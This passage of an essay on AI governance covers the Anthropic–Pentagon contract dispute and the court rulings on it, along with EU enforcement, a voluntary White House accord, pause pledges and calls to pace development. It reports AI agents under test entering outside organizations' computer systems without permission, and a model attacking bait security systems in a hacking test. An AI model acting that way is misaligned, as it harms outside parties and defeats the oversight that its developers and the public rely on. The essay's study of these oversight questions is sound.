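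Reporting has an advantage over most of a gatekeeper's other options because it passes the decision to officials who answer to courts and legislatures. OpenAI made the decision in their place when it did not report. It had not sought that authority, but it was the only party that could see the conversations. A legislature could set the threshold for reporting instead, so that a user's privacy and a town's safety did not depend on a company's internal rule. The lawsuits may settle the matter more crudely. If companies have to pay damages for attacks they failed to warn police about, but not for needless police visits, they will have a strong reason to report too much.

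### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means or see directly how the military used the model. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

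Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. DW (2026) quotes him calling mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values."

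Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, meaning a supplier that might expose the government to sabotage or spying, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

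Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. It won in California in August and lost in Washington, D.C., in September.

| Question | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the risk involve hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
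| Did it matter that officials skipped required procedures? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts upheld |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had given up its main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it, and now argued only that officials could no longer trust the company. Yet Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before he declared Anthropic a national security risk, and officials kept negotiating a contract afterward. The court left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers but found that it could not punish a company for its opinions.

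In a two-to-one decision, the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court accepted as evidence Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Officials feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court accepted the government's claim that no less restrictive measure was available. That claim seems doubtful, since the department could have ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another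 supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

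The administration's best argument is about accountability, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," as MeriTalk reported. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

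Both are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company. They are much weaker reasons for barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, or for forcing Anthropic to supply a product for uses it considers unsafe. Anthropic was declining to help a customer that had other suppliers, which is a mild form of override. Its refusal would be harder to defend if every capable AI company insisted on the same limits, because private firms would then be setting policy for an elected government. But if every company accepted "all lawful uses," the only limits left would be laws written before the technology existed.

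The appeals court's reasoning could make the second outcome more likely. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A company that wanted its model to refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and his coauthors recommend, would have to consider whether the Pentagon might call that refusal a supply chain risk.

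### Who checks the gatekeepers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, have independent experts test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. These powers are mainly a check on companies that allow too much, and do little for a researcher whom a company has wrongly turned away.

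The main federal arrangement in the United States is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but no one can enforce it in court. An auditor could still be useful if it published its findings, because customers, investors and legislators could act on them.

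Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed closer inspection, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see problems that a company would not report and that an annual audit might miss. Like the custodians of a divided key, they would be a weaker check if the company chose them or could dismiss them. Evaluators who can only advise also depend on someone else to stop a dangerous project.

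A company can easily change a promise to itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Without needing anyone's permission, it revised the pledge so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But competitors are close behind most of the time, so the exception covers the situation in which the pledge was most likely to matter.

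The companies have also had trouble controlling their own systems. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered the computer systems of outside organizations without permission. After one such incident, OpenAI quickly suspended much of the work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, and restored it one project at a time, at what it called "great cost" to its research. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer. But OpenAI itself decided when the danger had passed, and Rossiter wanted that decision made by someone other than whoever holds the power.

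OpenAI then tested whether Astra would repeat the behavior by giving models extremely hard hacking exercises, with the surrounding security systems left as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed, ran and reported the test itself while it had a product waiting for release. Outside evaluators could repeat the test with bait the company had not seen.

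### Whether governments should slow the developers

Some developers have asked for limits on themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors. If that continues, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. He called for embedded evaluators, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

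The reasoning follows from the problem with Anthropic's pause pledge, which is that each company may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to slow down alone. An outside authority could solve this by restricting all of them equally, which is Hobbes's argument for government applied to a handful of firms. Limiting a few large developers would also override far fewer people than a Panopticon, and officials can find and inspect the data centers those developers depend on. Skeptics have reason to check who benefits, because the leading companies might welcome a slower race that keeps them in front, and a rule written with their help could amount to capture.

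President Trump rejected the idea, saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and promising never to stifle AI. He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The argument against slowing down is that it would delay whatever good the technology can do, and that a country that slowed down alone might fall behind others. That second worry is reasonable, and it is why Amodei wanted the cooperation to be global.

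The remark about the president is much weaker. Relying on the president would make one person's judgment the safeguard against both reckless companies and the government's own misuse of AI, with no protection if voters choose badly or a later president wants the technology for himself.

The administration would not let Anthropic limit what the military did with AI, and it would not let worries about AI limit how fast companies built it. These positions are more consistent than they first appear, because in both cases the administration assumed that restrictions on the technology, rather than its use, need to be justified. Mill held a similar presumption, but he applied it to individuals and was much more suspicious of the state.

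If the US government slowed the leading American companies, the gap between closed and open models would limit what it could achieve alone. Closed models would still be ahead after a two-month pause, but a pause much longer than four months would let open models catch up unless their developers also slowed down. Some of those developers work in other countries, so a long pause would need either their governments' agreement or a power strong enough to impose it without that agreement.
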